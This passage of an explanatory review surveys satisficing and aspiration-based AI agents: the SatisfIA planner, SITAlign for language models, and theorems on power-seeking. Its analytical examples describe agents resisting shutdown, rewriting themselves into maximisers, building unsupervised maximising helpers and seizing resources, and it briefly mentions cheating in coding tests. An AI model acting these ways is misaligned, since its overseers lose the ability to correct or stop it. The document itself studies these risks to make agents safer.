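| Maximise or minimise | 58% | 0% | 42% | 2.5 | 3.0 |

All three meet the target, but the household would probably prefer the first. Meeting a target on average is good enough for a task that recurs, but not for controlling a climate. A household that eats 21 apples a week and wants five in reserve can set each week's target at 21 + (5 − x), where x is the current stock, so a shortfall one week raises the target for the next.

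Step 4 preserves the average by construction. In step 5, an action's range is the probability-weighted average of the ranges of the states it may lead to, plus any change on the way. Points a quarter of the way up those ranges therefore average to the point a quarter of the way up the action's range, once that change is added. Applying this from the plan's last action back to its first proves the guarantee that the whole plan meets the target.

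All of this assumes the model is right. If the bus actually reaches the market only half the time, the robot brings home 1.875 apples on average, and nothing in the procedure corrects the shortfall.

Using ranges can also allow a faulty counter to distort the result again. Suppose the paperclip machine is equally likely to receive either of two kinds of wire. With ordinary wire it can make at most ten clips, while the other kind allows the false reading of nine thousand. Before the wire arrives, the range runs from 0 to 4,505, and a target of nine lies about 0.2 per cent of the way up. The rescaled target is then 0.02 clips for ordinary wire and 18 for the other kind. The average count is nine, but the owner gets almost nothing from the ordinary wire, because the fault has stretched the range even though the agent never sets out to exploit it.

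A remedy is to measure the ranges between two moderate reference policies instead of the most extreme ones. If the operator's slow and fast runs were the two ends, the paperclip agent's target would stay near nine for both kinds of wire. The team suggests this remedy for a related reason. When step 3 moves a target to the end of an action's range and the agent takes that action, it behaves as a maximiser or a minimiser for the rest of the task, as the walking robot does when it buys as little as it can. The designer has to supply the reference policies and can guarantee only targets between them.

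### Several quantities at once

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities. The target becomes a region, and any combination of expected totals inside it is acceptable. For example, an agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro apiece. Nobody has to say how many euros an orange is worth, because the region determines which trade-offs are acceptable. The region has to be convex, so that a mixture of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable.

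In the climate example, the region is a rectangle in the plane of warming and GDP growth. "Without reducing GDP" is a plain threshold, as a satisficer would have, but Dima and colleagues require a bounded region, so the designer has to add an upper limit, which can be one that no policy could exceed. A larger problem is that the rectangle restricts only averages. An even chance of two degrees of cooling or four degrees of warming gives an expected warming of one degree, which is inside the rectangle. The designer can exclude this gamble because Dima and colleagues allow an event to count as a quantity, with the value 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The goal can then require that the probability of exceeding two degrees be at most, say, 1 per cent, provided that some policy can achieve this.

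With two quantities, the attainable averages form a polygon, which can have many corners. The agent replaces this polygon with a triangle whose corners are the results of three reference policies. For d quantities it needs d + 1 policies. At each step the agent chooses one action freely and d + 1 others to balance it, each moving the average towards a different corner. It shifts the target region, and shrinks it if necessary, until the region fits within what each action can attain. It then calculates the probabilities for these actions that keep the average inside the original region and make the freely chosen action as likely as possible.

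If the model is correct and the triangle overlaps the target region, the expected totals are certain to fall inside the region. Preparation time is proportional to the number of possible transitions (combinations of a state, an action and a next state). The time for each later step is proportional to the number of actions and does not depend on the number of states. For target regions of the simplest shape, the upper limit on the time per step grows with the fourth power of the number of quantities, so going from two quantities to four raises it sixteenfold.

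Dima and colleagues could not prove how long the search for suitable reference policies takes. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of quantities from one to eight, in random environments with ten steps and about a million possible histories. The average number of policies they had to try was always below 2d + 1, where d is the number of quantities, so it stayed below 17 for eight quantities. The method needs only modest computation for a planning method, but in most real tasks the number of states is the problem. A world described by 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states.

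The method can also make an ordinary satisficer stop accepting the maximum, even though its goal sets no upper limit. Suppose the goal is an expected total of at least nine. The target range at first runs from nine to the best attainable result. As the agent carries the range from state to state, it may shrink, and its upper end can fall below the best result then attainable.

### Choosing among the plans that meet the target

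Many policies can meet a target, whereas usually only one, or a few nearly equivalent ones, maximises a given quantity. The robot with 2.5 apples to fetch, for example, could walk, take the bus or mix the two. The SatisfIA team wants to use this freedom to choose among policies to make agents safer.

The simplest way to choose among actions that meet the target is at random. Dima and colleagues regard this as a safety measure in itself, by analogy with quantilizers, because a random action is very unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way. Heitzig doubts that it is enough, because the harmful ways of meeting a target may not be rare. The team therefore also scores actions on general safety criteria that require little knowledge of human values. An agent might prefer actions that keep the variance of the total low, stay close to what people do in similar tasks, or leave the world much as it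 was.

One of these criteria, **disordering potential**, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, or if it malfunctioned. Suppose a robot can pick up the key to a control room with eight on–off switches. With the key, it could set the switches in 256 ways, so its disordering potential would be 8 bits. If it could do only one thing without the key, its disordering potential would be zero. An agent that avoids high disordering potential leaves the key alone unless the task requires it.

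An agent that picks the plan with the best safety score is optimising again, and the safety score is a proxy too. In the team's own example of how this can go wrong, an agent has a week to collect fourteen apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. The team tried two simple criteria meant to discourage extreme actions. Under the first, the agent prefers actions that keep its target near the middle of the attainable range. It harvests six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third, then does nothing. Under the second, it prefers small harvests. It does nothing for four days, harvests two on the fifth and has to harvest six on each of the last two. Neither agent harvests two apples a day, which is the most even way to reach fourteen. When the team added the two criteria together, the agent still harvested six on the first day.

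The team attributes this to criteria that cover only one step ahead. Criteria such as disordering potential also cover later steps, and the team can compute them efficiently. But they may have gaps too, so the team concludes that an agent should not strictly minimise any of these criteria, or any combination of them. Instead, it should draw its candidate actions at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(−β × loss), where the loss is the combined safety score (lower is safer) and β sets how strongly the score counts.

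How much protection this gives depends on β. The team proposes setting it so that the most likely action is only a fixed number of times as likely as the least likely one. With 1,000 candidates and a factor of ten, the agent chooses no action more than about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent if all were equally likely. A badly flawed safety score can therefore raise the probability of a harmful action at most about tenfold, a bound similar to a quantilizer's. However, that increase is relative to an even choice among everything the machine can do, including actions that no person would take. The factor also compounds from step to step, as it does for an agent that quantilizes each action separately.

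The worry is justified for an agent that strictly minimises its safety score. Randomness reduces the worry as long as there are many actions to choose from, but there may be few towards the end of a task. By the last two days, the agent that put off its harvest must take six apples.

The basic method still requires some optimisation, because it has to find the highest and lowest attainable totals before it can aim between them. The finished agent has worked out the plans that would reach those extremes, though it does not set out to follow them.

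### Learning to hit a target

In 2023, before the project turned to planning, an intern supervised by Heitzig spent two months on agents that learn by trial and error. The intern adapted Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent gradually improves its estimate of the total reward each action leads to.

In one version, the agent aims at each step for a fixed fraction λ of the way from its lowest estimate to its highest. In bandit tasks, the total reward rose linearly with λ, as one would hope. In a boat race on a small grid, it seemed to rise with the square of λ. The intern also constructed a simple task in which the total is 20λ², so an agent aiming halfway collects 5 out of a possible 20. A designer who sets λ therefore cannot tell in advance how much the agent will collect or how close it will come to maximising.

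Another version takes a target for the total and rescales it at each step, much as the planner does. It showed promise in bandit tasks but fell short in more complex ones, mainly because hitting a target requires more accurate estimates than maximising does. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 4, but the agent estimates them at 5 and 2. A maximiser still picks the better action because the estimates are in the right order. An agent with a target of 4 picks the better action two times in three, expecting an average of 4, but gets an average of 8.

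Estimates of this kind typically start too low. In the bandit task, the agent at first took the best actions whatever its target, because it estimated that only those would reach the target. Later in training, when it was overshooting, it lowered its average by avoiding rewards towards the end of each run.

Subtracting each reward from the target as it arrives was more reliable, because an agent that has underestimated its actions can correct for this later. But this method isn't guaranteed to meet the target. Suppose an agent has a target of 10, and its first action brings either 15 or 1 with equal probability. After the 1, it collects another 9 and reaches the target. After the 15, it would need to lose 5, which the task doesn't allow, so its average total is 12.5 instead of 10.

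In the last version, the intern trained the upper and lower estimates separately. After a million training steps, rescaling did as well as subtraction in the bandit task and the boat race, but it still did poorly on an empty grid where the agent only had to walk to the exit. During training, the low-scoring policy had mostly stayed in one corner while the high-scoring one went to the exit, so the two sets of estimates may have come from different parts of the grid. The intern did not have time to test this explanation.

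The team then moved to planning because most of its difficulties came from the learning algorithms, not the targets. Dima and colleagues later reported that preliminary experiments with a single quantity suggest learning can work after all, but gave no figures. The decision transformer, an existing method with the same kind of goal, trains a neural network to predict which action will lead to whatever total the user asks for.

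### Thresholds for language models

Developers who want answers that are both helpful and harmless often maximise a weighted sum of scores from several reward models. The weights are hard to choose, and this method treats every quality as worth increasing without limit. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes SITAlign, which instead maximises one reward while keeping the others above set thresholds. It does this while the model is writing, so the model needs no retraining and each user can have different thresholds.

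SITAlign builds an answer one token at a time. It takes the tokens that the original model considers most likely, and for each of them estimates the average score that the finished answer would get from each reward model. It then chooses a token with probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^((weighted sum of estimated scores)/β₁),

where β₁ is the strength of the KL penalty for leaving the original model. The main reward has a weight of one. The thresholds determine the other weights, and a requirement that the answer already meets with room to spare gets a weight of zero. Finding the exact weights for every token would take too long, so SITAlign uses an approximation.

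To support the idea of a threshold, the researchers generated answers with the language model Zephyr-7B-β and scored them for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90 per cent of the answers that scored at least −12 to be harmless. In the main comparison, SITAlign maximised helpfulness subject to a threshold on harmlessness. The share of its answers that GPT-4 rated at least as helpful as the alternative was 22.3 per cent higher than for the best existing method of combining rewards. With a threshold on humour instead, the advantage was about 10 per cent.

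As the formula shows, SITAlign still maximises a weighted sum, but it uses the thresholds to recalculate the weights for every token, so the developer does not have to fix them in advance. This is useful in practice because a developer can more easily say which harmlessness scores are acceptable than how much helpfulness one point of harmlessness is worth. The thresholds do not correct errors in the helpfulness score, which SITAlign raises as far as the penalty for departing from the original model allows.

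The threshold is also less strict than it looks. It applies to an expected score, so nine answers at −10 and one at −30 meet a threshold of −12, because they average exactly that. Even if every answer met the threshold, up to one in ten could still be harmful by the test used to justify it. That test used ordinary answers from the model, whereas SITAlign looks for the most helpful answers that pass. If helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, many of these will score just above −12, where harmful answers are probably more common than at higher scores.

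Keeping each answer above a threshold is a different task from holding a quantity near a target over a long run. Suppose a language model manages a household's apples for a year and is told to keep the stock between 5 and 26. SITAlign would evaluate each shopping list separately, so a polite, harmless order for 20 apples would pass whether the store was empty or full. The planner avoids this by including the stock in its state and passing a new target forward after every step. A language model that has only the instruction in its prompt must track the stock and update the target itself, and if it had learned to treat every purchase as progress, it would keep buying.

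## Would a satisficing agent stay one, and would it seek less power?

If a designer gives an agent a threshold because maximisers seem dangerous, the designer is relying on the agent to keep it. An agent that can edit its own program might remove the threshold. It might also build a second machine without one, or keep the threshold and find that the surest way to reach it is to control more of its surroundings.

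### Why a satisficer might rewrite itself

Armstrong's argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* starts from a comparison. A maximiser of some utility function U always takes the action with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes takes another. So unless other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers,

E[U | there is a maximiser of U] ≥ E[U | there is a satisficer of U].

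Suppose a satisficer has found a complicated strategy that would reach its threshold. Instead of carrying out the strategy, it can turn itself into a maximiser, which will carry out that strategy or a better one. For a program that can rewrite itself, this change may be simple, while the strategy may take months of work. Armstrong concluded that designers should assume a satisficer is likely to be as dangerous as a maximiser, unless it has been programmed with exceptionally good rules against this change.

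The inequality alone does not give the satisficer a motive to become a maximiser, since it has no interest in a higher score once it has enough. One reader asked why a satisficer already doing well enough would not remain one. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximiser would itself meet the threshold, whereas staying a satisficer might not. This makes the change acceptable to the agent, but necessary only if staying a satisficer would not meet the threshold.

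A commenter called BruceyB found a case where it does. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, goes on a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 clips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can refuse in order to get 10. Sally knows that after a win she will take the 9, because 9 is enough. Before the toss, her prospects are therefore

- as a satisficer, ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5
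- as a maximiser, ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

She rewrites herself because only that option meets her threshold. If she chose at random between two acceptable prizes, staying a satisficer would be worth 8.75, which is still below the threshold.

The example works only if Sally follows the acceptance rule, accepting any option whose expected utility reaches the threshold, and if she applies the rule afresh at each decision and foresees that she will. Under Simon's 1955 test, which requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory, the change would not help her, because no plan rules out the 8 clips.

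Sally also doesn't have to become a maximiser in general. She only has to make sure she refuses the 9, for example by telling the host in advance. An agent that chooses a whole policy before the show and sticks to it would do this without rewriting itself. Armstrong concluded that such an agent already behaves like a maximiser in many situations, but added that one with limited computing power might still rewrite itself in case it could not work out every correct move beforehand. However, the agent's policy matches a maximiser's here only because no other policy reaches nine. With a threshold of 8.5, both policies would be acceptable, and the agent's tie-breaker would decide between them.

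Armstrong also tried to design a satisficer that must keep its expected utility above the threshold. This agent would blind itself or turn itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because its expected utility cannot fall if it receives no new information.

### Flat utilities and upper bounds

If Sally's utility is capped, so that clips beyond the ninth are worth nothing to her, she has no motive to become a maximiser. The 10 clips count as 9, and her expected utility is 8.5 whether she changes or not. In other situations she would have a reason to refuse the change, because a maximiser of the number of clips would take gambles that are almost worthless to her. When a reader raised this objection, Armstrong replied that an agent with a capped utility is already a maximiser, and the two agreed that they had been using "satisficer" differently.

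Another reader pointed out that an agent with several thresholds might not want to maximise any one quantity, since that could ruin the others. Armstrong thought that such an agent reduces to one with a single threshold. If it needs nine clips and nine pins, its combined utility is the smaller of (clips − 9) and (pins − 9), and the expected value of that utility must be positive. But this is a stricter test than two separate thresholds. A coin toss that yields either 20 clips or 20 pins gives an average of 10 of each, so it passes both separate tests. It fails the combined test because one of the two quantities is always nine short. Armstrong's reduction still shows that having several thresholds doesn't in itself prevent maximising, because the agent could turn into a maximiser of the combined utility, although it would then have to provide both goods.

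Armstrong returned to the subject in *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017). An agent that must keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper bound generally has no reason to turn itself into a maximiser, because a maximiser would overshoot the upper bound. If Sally wanted her expected number of clips to lie between 8.4 and 8.8, she would remain a satisficer, because becoming a maximiser would raise it to 9.

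An upper bound on an average has the same weakness as an aspiration-based agent's target average. An agent that aims for between 9 and 11 clips on average could, with a probability of one in 100,000, start a maximising program that makes a million clips, and otherwise do nothing. The designer can rule this out by applying the bounds to each outcome, giving 9 to 11 clips a utility of 1 and any other number a utility of 0. But the agent then maximises its chance of landing within the bounds and, like an agent with a capped utility, may keep recounting its clips.

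### Leaving the work to a maximiser

An agent that does not aim to become a maximiser may still build one. Suppose the paperclip agent with the capped utility has a 99 per cent chance of making nine clips by itself and would otherwise make none. It could instead build a helper that makes as many clips as possible and has a 99.9 per cent chance of making at least nine. The agent values its own work at 0.99 × 9 = 8.91 and the helper's at 0.999 × 9 = 8.991, so it builds the helper.

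When the tray holds nine clips, the helper carries on. The agent has no reason to stop it, because the agent's utility function is flat past that point and further clips are neither good nor bad. The same flatness removed the agent's motive for becoming a maximiser. One commenter on Armstrong's post warned in 2009 that a satisficer's maximising helpers might keep running unsupervised after the satisficer had reached its goal. Another noted that a helper could be dangerous without being a maximiser, as a paperclip factory that copies itself would be.

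A designer could forbid the agent to build maximisers, but Armstrong thought such a rule would be very hard to write. A program that finds the shortest delivery route is a maximiser, and most owners would want the agent to use it. The rule would have to allow that program, forbid one that will buy up all the wire in the city, and cover programs nobody has written yet.

According to MIRI, building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice, but it is not necessarily a good way to carry out Taylor's alternative, quantilizing. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer takes any given action at most 100 times as often as it occurs in the base distribution, however well the action scores. If the base distribution matches the behaviour of a human operator who would start an unsupervised maximiser in one decision out of a million, the quantilizer would do so in at most one out of 10,000.

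Even with this protection, the quantilizer in this example could have a 63 per cent chance of starting a maximiser at least once over 10,000 decisions. The protection also depends on the base distribution. Engineers routinely hand problems to optimising software, so if the base distribution comes from their behaviour, delegation is an ordinary action, and the quantilizer may delegate far more often than they do. The protection then depends on that software being harmless even when a capable agent selects the problems.

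### Changes in other directions

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) studies agents that can modify themselves and that accept any action whose expected value is within a small amount ε of the best. Their performance and their alignment with the original goal may deteriorate exponentially over time.

With discounting, a small tolerance can allow a large loss. An agent with discount factor γ multiplies a loss t steps ahead by γ^t, so a change to its program with a discounted loss of ε can cause an actual loss of up to ε/γ^t at that step. For a loss 50 steps ahead, this is 194 times the original tolerance if γ = 0.9, but only 1.7 times if γ = 0.99. The agent makes the change because the discounted loss looks negligible, and its later self, which may by then have different goals, has no reason to undo it.

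These figures describe the worst case. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* considers agents that optimise perfectly on slightly mistaken knowledge. Because these agents never make a change that looks harmful to them, their performance does not deteriorate in this way, which makes optimising the more stable procedure in this respect.

A satisficer with a fixed threshold is similarly unconstrained whenever it expects to exceed that threshold. If it expects twelve clips and needs nine, it can accept a change that makes it a maximiser, accept one that loses it three clips, or stay as it is. Which it does depends on its tie-breaker. A tie-breaker that favours leaving the program as it is would prevent unnecessary changes, but it would not stop Sally, who has to change to reach her threshold.

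### Counting the goals that favour survival

Many writers on AI risk argue that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to stay switched on, gather resources and keep their options open, which they call **instrumental convergence**. An agent that needs only nine paperclips might seem to be an exception, because such a modest goal seems to require little power.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, gives a reason to doubt that a satisficing agent would seek less power. Earlier work by Turner and other colleagues had shown that, for most reward functions, the best policy keeps options open. The paper's theorem extends this result to agents that do not optimise.

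In the main example, Pac-Man can go left or right. If he goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent assigns the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. There are six ways to do this, which the theorem treats as relabellings of one utility function. Death has the highest utility in two of them and a fruit has the highest in the other four, so a maximiser keeps Pac-Man alive in those four.

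The count holds because, for every utility function that makes death the best outcome, swapping the utility of death with that of either the cherry or the apple produces one under which survival is best. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure **retargetable** if changing its goal in this way redirects its choice. In general, if the outcomes open to a survivor contain n separate copies of those open to an agent that dies, then the relabellings that make survival more likely than death are at least n times as numerous as those that make death more likely.

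Turner and Tadepalli prove this for a satisficer that picks at random among the options that reach its threshold. With a threshold of 3, the outcomes worth 10 and 5 are both acceptable.

| Agent | Relabellings where it surely lives | Where the outcome is uncertain | Where it surely dies | Average chance of living |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 4 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 2 | 4 (an even chance each) | 0 | 67% |
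| Satisficer, threshold 0 | 0 | 6 (a two in three chance each) | 0 | 67% |

(The caption to their own calculation claims a strict preference for survival in two-thirds of the relabellings for every procedure they list. For the satisficer, their figures show it in only one-third, with ties in the rest, which still satisfies the theorem.)

The last column is the same in every row because these agents consider only the utility of an outcome. Across the six relabellings, each outcome takes each utility equally often, so each agent picks each outcome a third of the time on average. If survival led to 999 outcomes instead of two, the maximiser and both satisficers would survive 99.9 per cent of the time on average. Lowering the threshold makes the agent's behaviour depend less on its particular goal, but it does not make the agent choose survival less often on average.

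The theorem covers any other procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. For example, an agent that aims for a utility of exactly 5 lives under four of the six relabellings, as does an agent that seeks the lowest utility.

All these agents choose among outcomes and know how to reach them. In Pac-Man, an agent that picks a final outcome at random and then steers towards it would usually have to keep Pac-Man alive to reach it, whereas an agent that presses buttons at random would soon run him into a ghost.

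Turner and Tadepalli make the same point with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player leaves a starting room to collect treasure. Far more final screens are possible outside that room than inside it, so an agent that can reach them all will leave the room under most goals. DQN, a well-known early learning algorithm, was not capable enough to find the way out, so no choice of goal could make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable algorithms to be easier to retarget and therefore more inclined to seek power, but they say that extending this from games to the real world is speculative.

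### A human-like base distribution

The theorem covers quantilizers only when the base distribution is **uniform**, meaning every option has the same probability before the agent ranks them. Taylor intended the base distribution to resemble human behaviour, and that changes the result.

Suppose that an operator is about to switch off an agent. The agent can comply, or it can resist in one of two ways, and the three options again have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. With a uniform base distribution and q = 0.5, the agent resists with probability one-third if compliance has the highest utility and two-thirds if it comes second, and always resists if it comes last. The average is again 67 per cent.

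Now suppose that people in the agent's position would comply 98 per cent of the time and resist in each of the two ways 1 per cent of the time. The quantilizer with q = 0.5 then resists 0, 2 or 4 per cent of the time in the same three cases. It can at most double the 2 per cent chance of resistance in the base distribution, so it complies at least 96 per cent of the time whatever its goal.

The value of q still matters. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer chooses only from the top hundredth of the base distribution. If a form of resistance ranks highest and makes up at least a hundredth of that distribution, the agent resists every time. The theorem does not apply to a quantilizer with a human-like base distribution, but such an agent stays compliant only if resistance is much rarer than q.

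### Choosing by more than expected utility

Heitzig has replied that Turner's argument does not apply to aspiration-based agents, which aim for a target range, because they would use additional safety criteria to choose among policies. He suspected that the argument assumed a random choice. Turner and Tadepalli's proof requires only that the procedure ignore everything but expected utility, so the choice need not be random. Heitzig is still right that his agents fall outside the proof, because a safety criterion depends on other features of a plan, such as how many states the agent could reach afterwards.

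Such a criterion affects a satisficer more than a maximiser. If the agent facing shutdown must also comply whenever compliance is acceptable, the maximiser still resists in the four cases where a form of resistance has the highest utility, because compliance is not acceptable to it in those cases. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 resists only in the two cases where compliance is worth 0, and one with a threshold of 0 never resists. Lowering the threshold made no difference to the average on its own, but it increases the number of cases in which the safety criterion applies.

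The criterion has to identify powerful positions correctly, and doing so is computationally hard. Counting all the states an agent could reach may be infeasible in a large environment, so Heitzig's group has been looking for approximations that the agent can calculate step by step.

Such a criterion also cannot help if every acceptable plan requires power. One critic of the project imagined an agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips. Although the agent isn't maximising anything, people would probably try to stop it, and the surest way to reach its target might be to stop them from interfering. Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a severe problem, but answered that a well-designed system should refuse such a task. He describes aspirations as one potentially necessary ingredient of safety, not a complete plan.

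### What a count of goals can predict

The theorem counts possible goals, and further argument is needed to show what any agent will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that writers on AI risk often conflate: that power may help an agent achieve many different goals, that agents with those goals may therefore pursue power, and that they may pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

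He criticises the 2021 theorem about optimal agents and expects much of his criticism to apply to later extensions. One objection is to the theorem's method of counting. Suppose designers replace the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same reasoning implies that most goals favour entering it. In the Pac-Man example, Pac-Man might get to choose among eight afterlives when the ghost kills him. There would then be ten possible outcomes, eight of them after death, and a maximiser would seek death under 80 per cent of the relabellings.

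Thorstad draws a dilemma from this. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy remedy for the danger. If agents would instead see that all its states amount to much the same thing, then the number of states is a poor guide to their behaviour. The second answer is more plausible. It leaves room for a weaker argument that staying switched on gives an agent more options, but anyone who makes this argument has to show that the options differ in ways that matter to the kind of agents people build.

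His other main objection is to the relabellings themselves. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but not necessarily one he could easily have had. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do to her greatly increases the number of relabellings that favour a crime, but does not make him more likely to commit one. Similarly, the number of goals that favour resisting shutdown is weak evidence of how likely training is to produce one of them.

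Thorstad adds that language models understand morality better than the simple agents in the usual examples of misdirected goals. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a model will act during a task, and the cheating METR recorded in coding tests is a reason for caution.

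Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to bring training into the theory by counting only the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. They illustrate such goals with CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit what the agent learned, and when testers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

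Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that a trained agent can shut down or carry on in a situation from which it can reach none of the states it met in training. Training did not constrain the rewards of these new states, so swapping them gives another goal consistent with training. If shutting down was best under the original goal, swapping its reward with that of a state the agent can revisit makes carrying on better, because the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly. With nine such states, avoiding shutdown is better under at least nine in ten of the goals consistent with training.

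This answers part of Thorstad's objection, since training now restricts the goals. But the proof assumes that training picks at random among all the goals that fit, which is the kind of assumption he rejects. It also assumes that rewards are never negative and that the agent gives great weight to the future. Finally, it concerns optimal policies, whereas a satisficer may find the single reward for shutting down enough and not need the repeated reward for carrying on.

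### When an agent with a threshold would want power

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. He defines an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an expected-utility maximiser with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will run at least a small risk to reach it.

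Real choices seldom have this form, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that in such cases no complete ranking of options by power predicts what agents with unknown goals will choose. In his example, an agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the rest equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten possible outcomes, the choice looks like this.

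| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one outcome out | Expected utility of favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent is an all-or-nothing satisficer with a low threshold. It wants protection against the one bad outcome and does not care which of the good ones it gets. Raising the threshold until only one outcome passes turns it into the hard-to-please agent, which wants control over exactly what happens. The threshold therefore affects which kind of power is useful to an agent, even where we cannot predict from it how much power the agent will seek.

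Tarsney thinks that predictions based on power are most reliable for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most expected-utility maximisers would find such power tempting unless their prospects were already very good or the attempt required giving up a great deal. In a world of many competing agents, where none can get close to absolute power and trying to is very risky, the general usefulness of power predicts much less about what an agent will do.

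With a suitable threshold, an agent can rate modest prospects as very good. Suppose the paperclip agent can either work quietly with the wire it has or seize all the factory's wire. If it seizes the wire, it has a 95 per cent chance of making a million clips and a 5 per cent chance of being scrapped before it makes any. If it works quietly, it makes either nine clips or none. The table shows which option the agent chooses at two levels of reliability for quiet work.

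| Agent | Quiet work succeeds 99% of the time | Quiet work succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser of the number of clips | seizes the wire | seizes the wire |
| Capped utility, nothing beyond nine clips | works quietly (8.91 against 8.55) | seizes the wire (8.55 against 8.1) |
| Acceptance rule, threshold 8.9 | accepts either plan | seizes the wire, since only that plan passes |

The agent with the capped utility has no use for a million clips, but it will take the whole supply of wire if that is the more reliable way to get nine. The agent with the acceptance rule seizes the wire when quiet work is not reliable enough to pass, and otherwise its tie-breaker decides. If the owner lowered its threshold from 8.9 to 8, quiet work would pass even at 90 per cent reliability, and a tie-breaker that favours using less wire would keep the agent at its own machine.

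## Is a satisficing agent easier to predict and to deal with?

Lowering the paperclip agent's threshold from 8.9 to 8 makes quiet work acceptable, but seizing the wire remains acceptable too, so the owner cannot tell from the threshold which plan the agent will choose. With a capable maximiser, she can usually foresee the result but not the steps. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict any of the grandmaster's moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, generalises this to agents that are smarter than their observers. Anyone who could predict every move would play just as well, so a less capable observer can predict only that the agent will reach its goal.

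We can predict part of a maximiser's plan from its goal, because all the best plans share certain features. If wire is the only limit on output, an agent that makes as many clips as possible will not leave usable wire on the reel. An agent that needs nine clips may leave the reel nearly full, or use it all and throw the surplus away. Its goal lets us predict only that the clip counter will probably reach nine.

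### Choosing among acceptable plans

Suppose an agent has one minute to press a button that makes a paperclip. A clip is worth one unit, and the agent accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.5. Just pressing the button meets this threshold, but so do plans in which the agent first copies itself to another computer or writes a novel. One critic of satisficing concluded that such an agent's behaviour is undefined. Nobody has specified what it should minimise, even though people imagine that it will do the minimum required.

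A satisficer may go to a lot of trouble for no gain. Some readers objected that an agent would not do this, which is true of people, because they value their time. But even if the designer subtracts a penalty for effort from each plan's utility, a satisficer still accepts every plan that stays above the threshold, including laborious ones. It avoids needless effort only if it also has a tie-breaking rule that picks the easiest acceptable plan.

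A running program always does something definite, so every satisficer has a tie-breaker, even if it is only the order in which a programmer listed the options. The paperclip machine, for example, might have 1,000 settings, 200 of which are expected to make nine clips.

If the agent takes the first acceptable option it finds, anyone who knows the order of search and the agent's estimates can predict its choice exactly. But someone else may control the order. For example, an agent might book the first flight under $300 that a travel site lists, and the site may sort flights by the commission it earns.

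If the agent picks **at random**, reordering the list has no effect, though a seller could still fill it with near-identical offers. The owner can predict that the agent will choose each of the 200 settings 0.5 per cent of the time, but not which one it will choose next. If one setting ruins the machine, the agent has a 39 per cent chance of using it at least once in 100 choices.

The agent could also take the **least unusual** acceptable setting, the one that the operator has used most often for the same kind of wire. The owner can then predict the choice from the operator's log. When the operator has never used any of the acceptable settings, the agent needs another rule, such as asking her. The safety criteria that the SatisfIA team proposes are tie-breakers too, but they take more computing to predict. Where good records exist, the least unusual setting is the best choice for an owner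 who wants to know what the machine will do tomorrow. (Who gains from each rule is a question of values.)

### Small errors near the maximum and near the threshold

Suppose an agent has two options with true values of 10.0 and 9.9. If it underestimates the first by 0.2, a maximiser switches to the second, but a satisficer with a threshold of 9 still accepts both. If a third option is worth 8.9, however, overestimating it by 0.2 makes the satisficer accept an option that is actually below its threshold.

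If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, a maximiser choosing between the first two options takes the worse one 36 per cent of the time. The satisficer wrongly rejects the option worth 9.9 about three times in a million but wrongly accepts the one worth 8.9 in 31 per cent of cases.

The maximiser often makes mistakes here, but each loses only 0.1. In general, if no estimate is off by more than 0.2, a maximiser's choice is at most 0.4 worse than the best option. A satisficer can lose more from a mistake. If it examines the option worth 8.9 first and overestimates it, it stops there and never reaches the one worth 9.9, which is a whole unit better. The owner may not mind, since the result is only 0.1 short of what she asked for.

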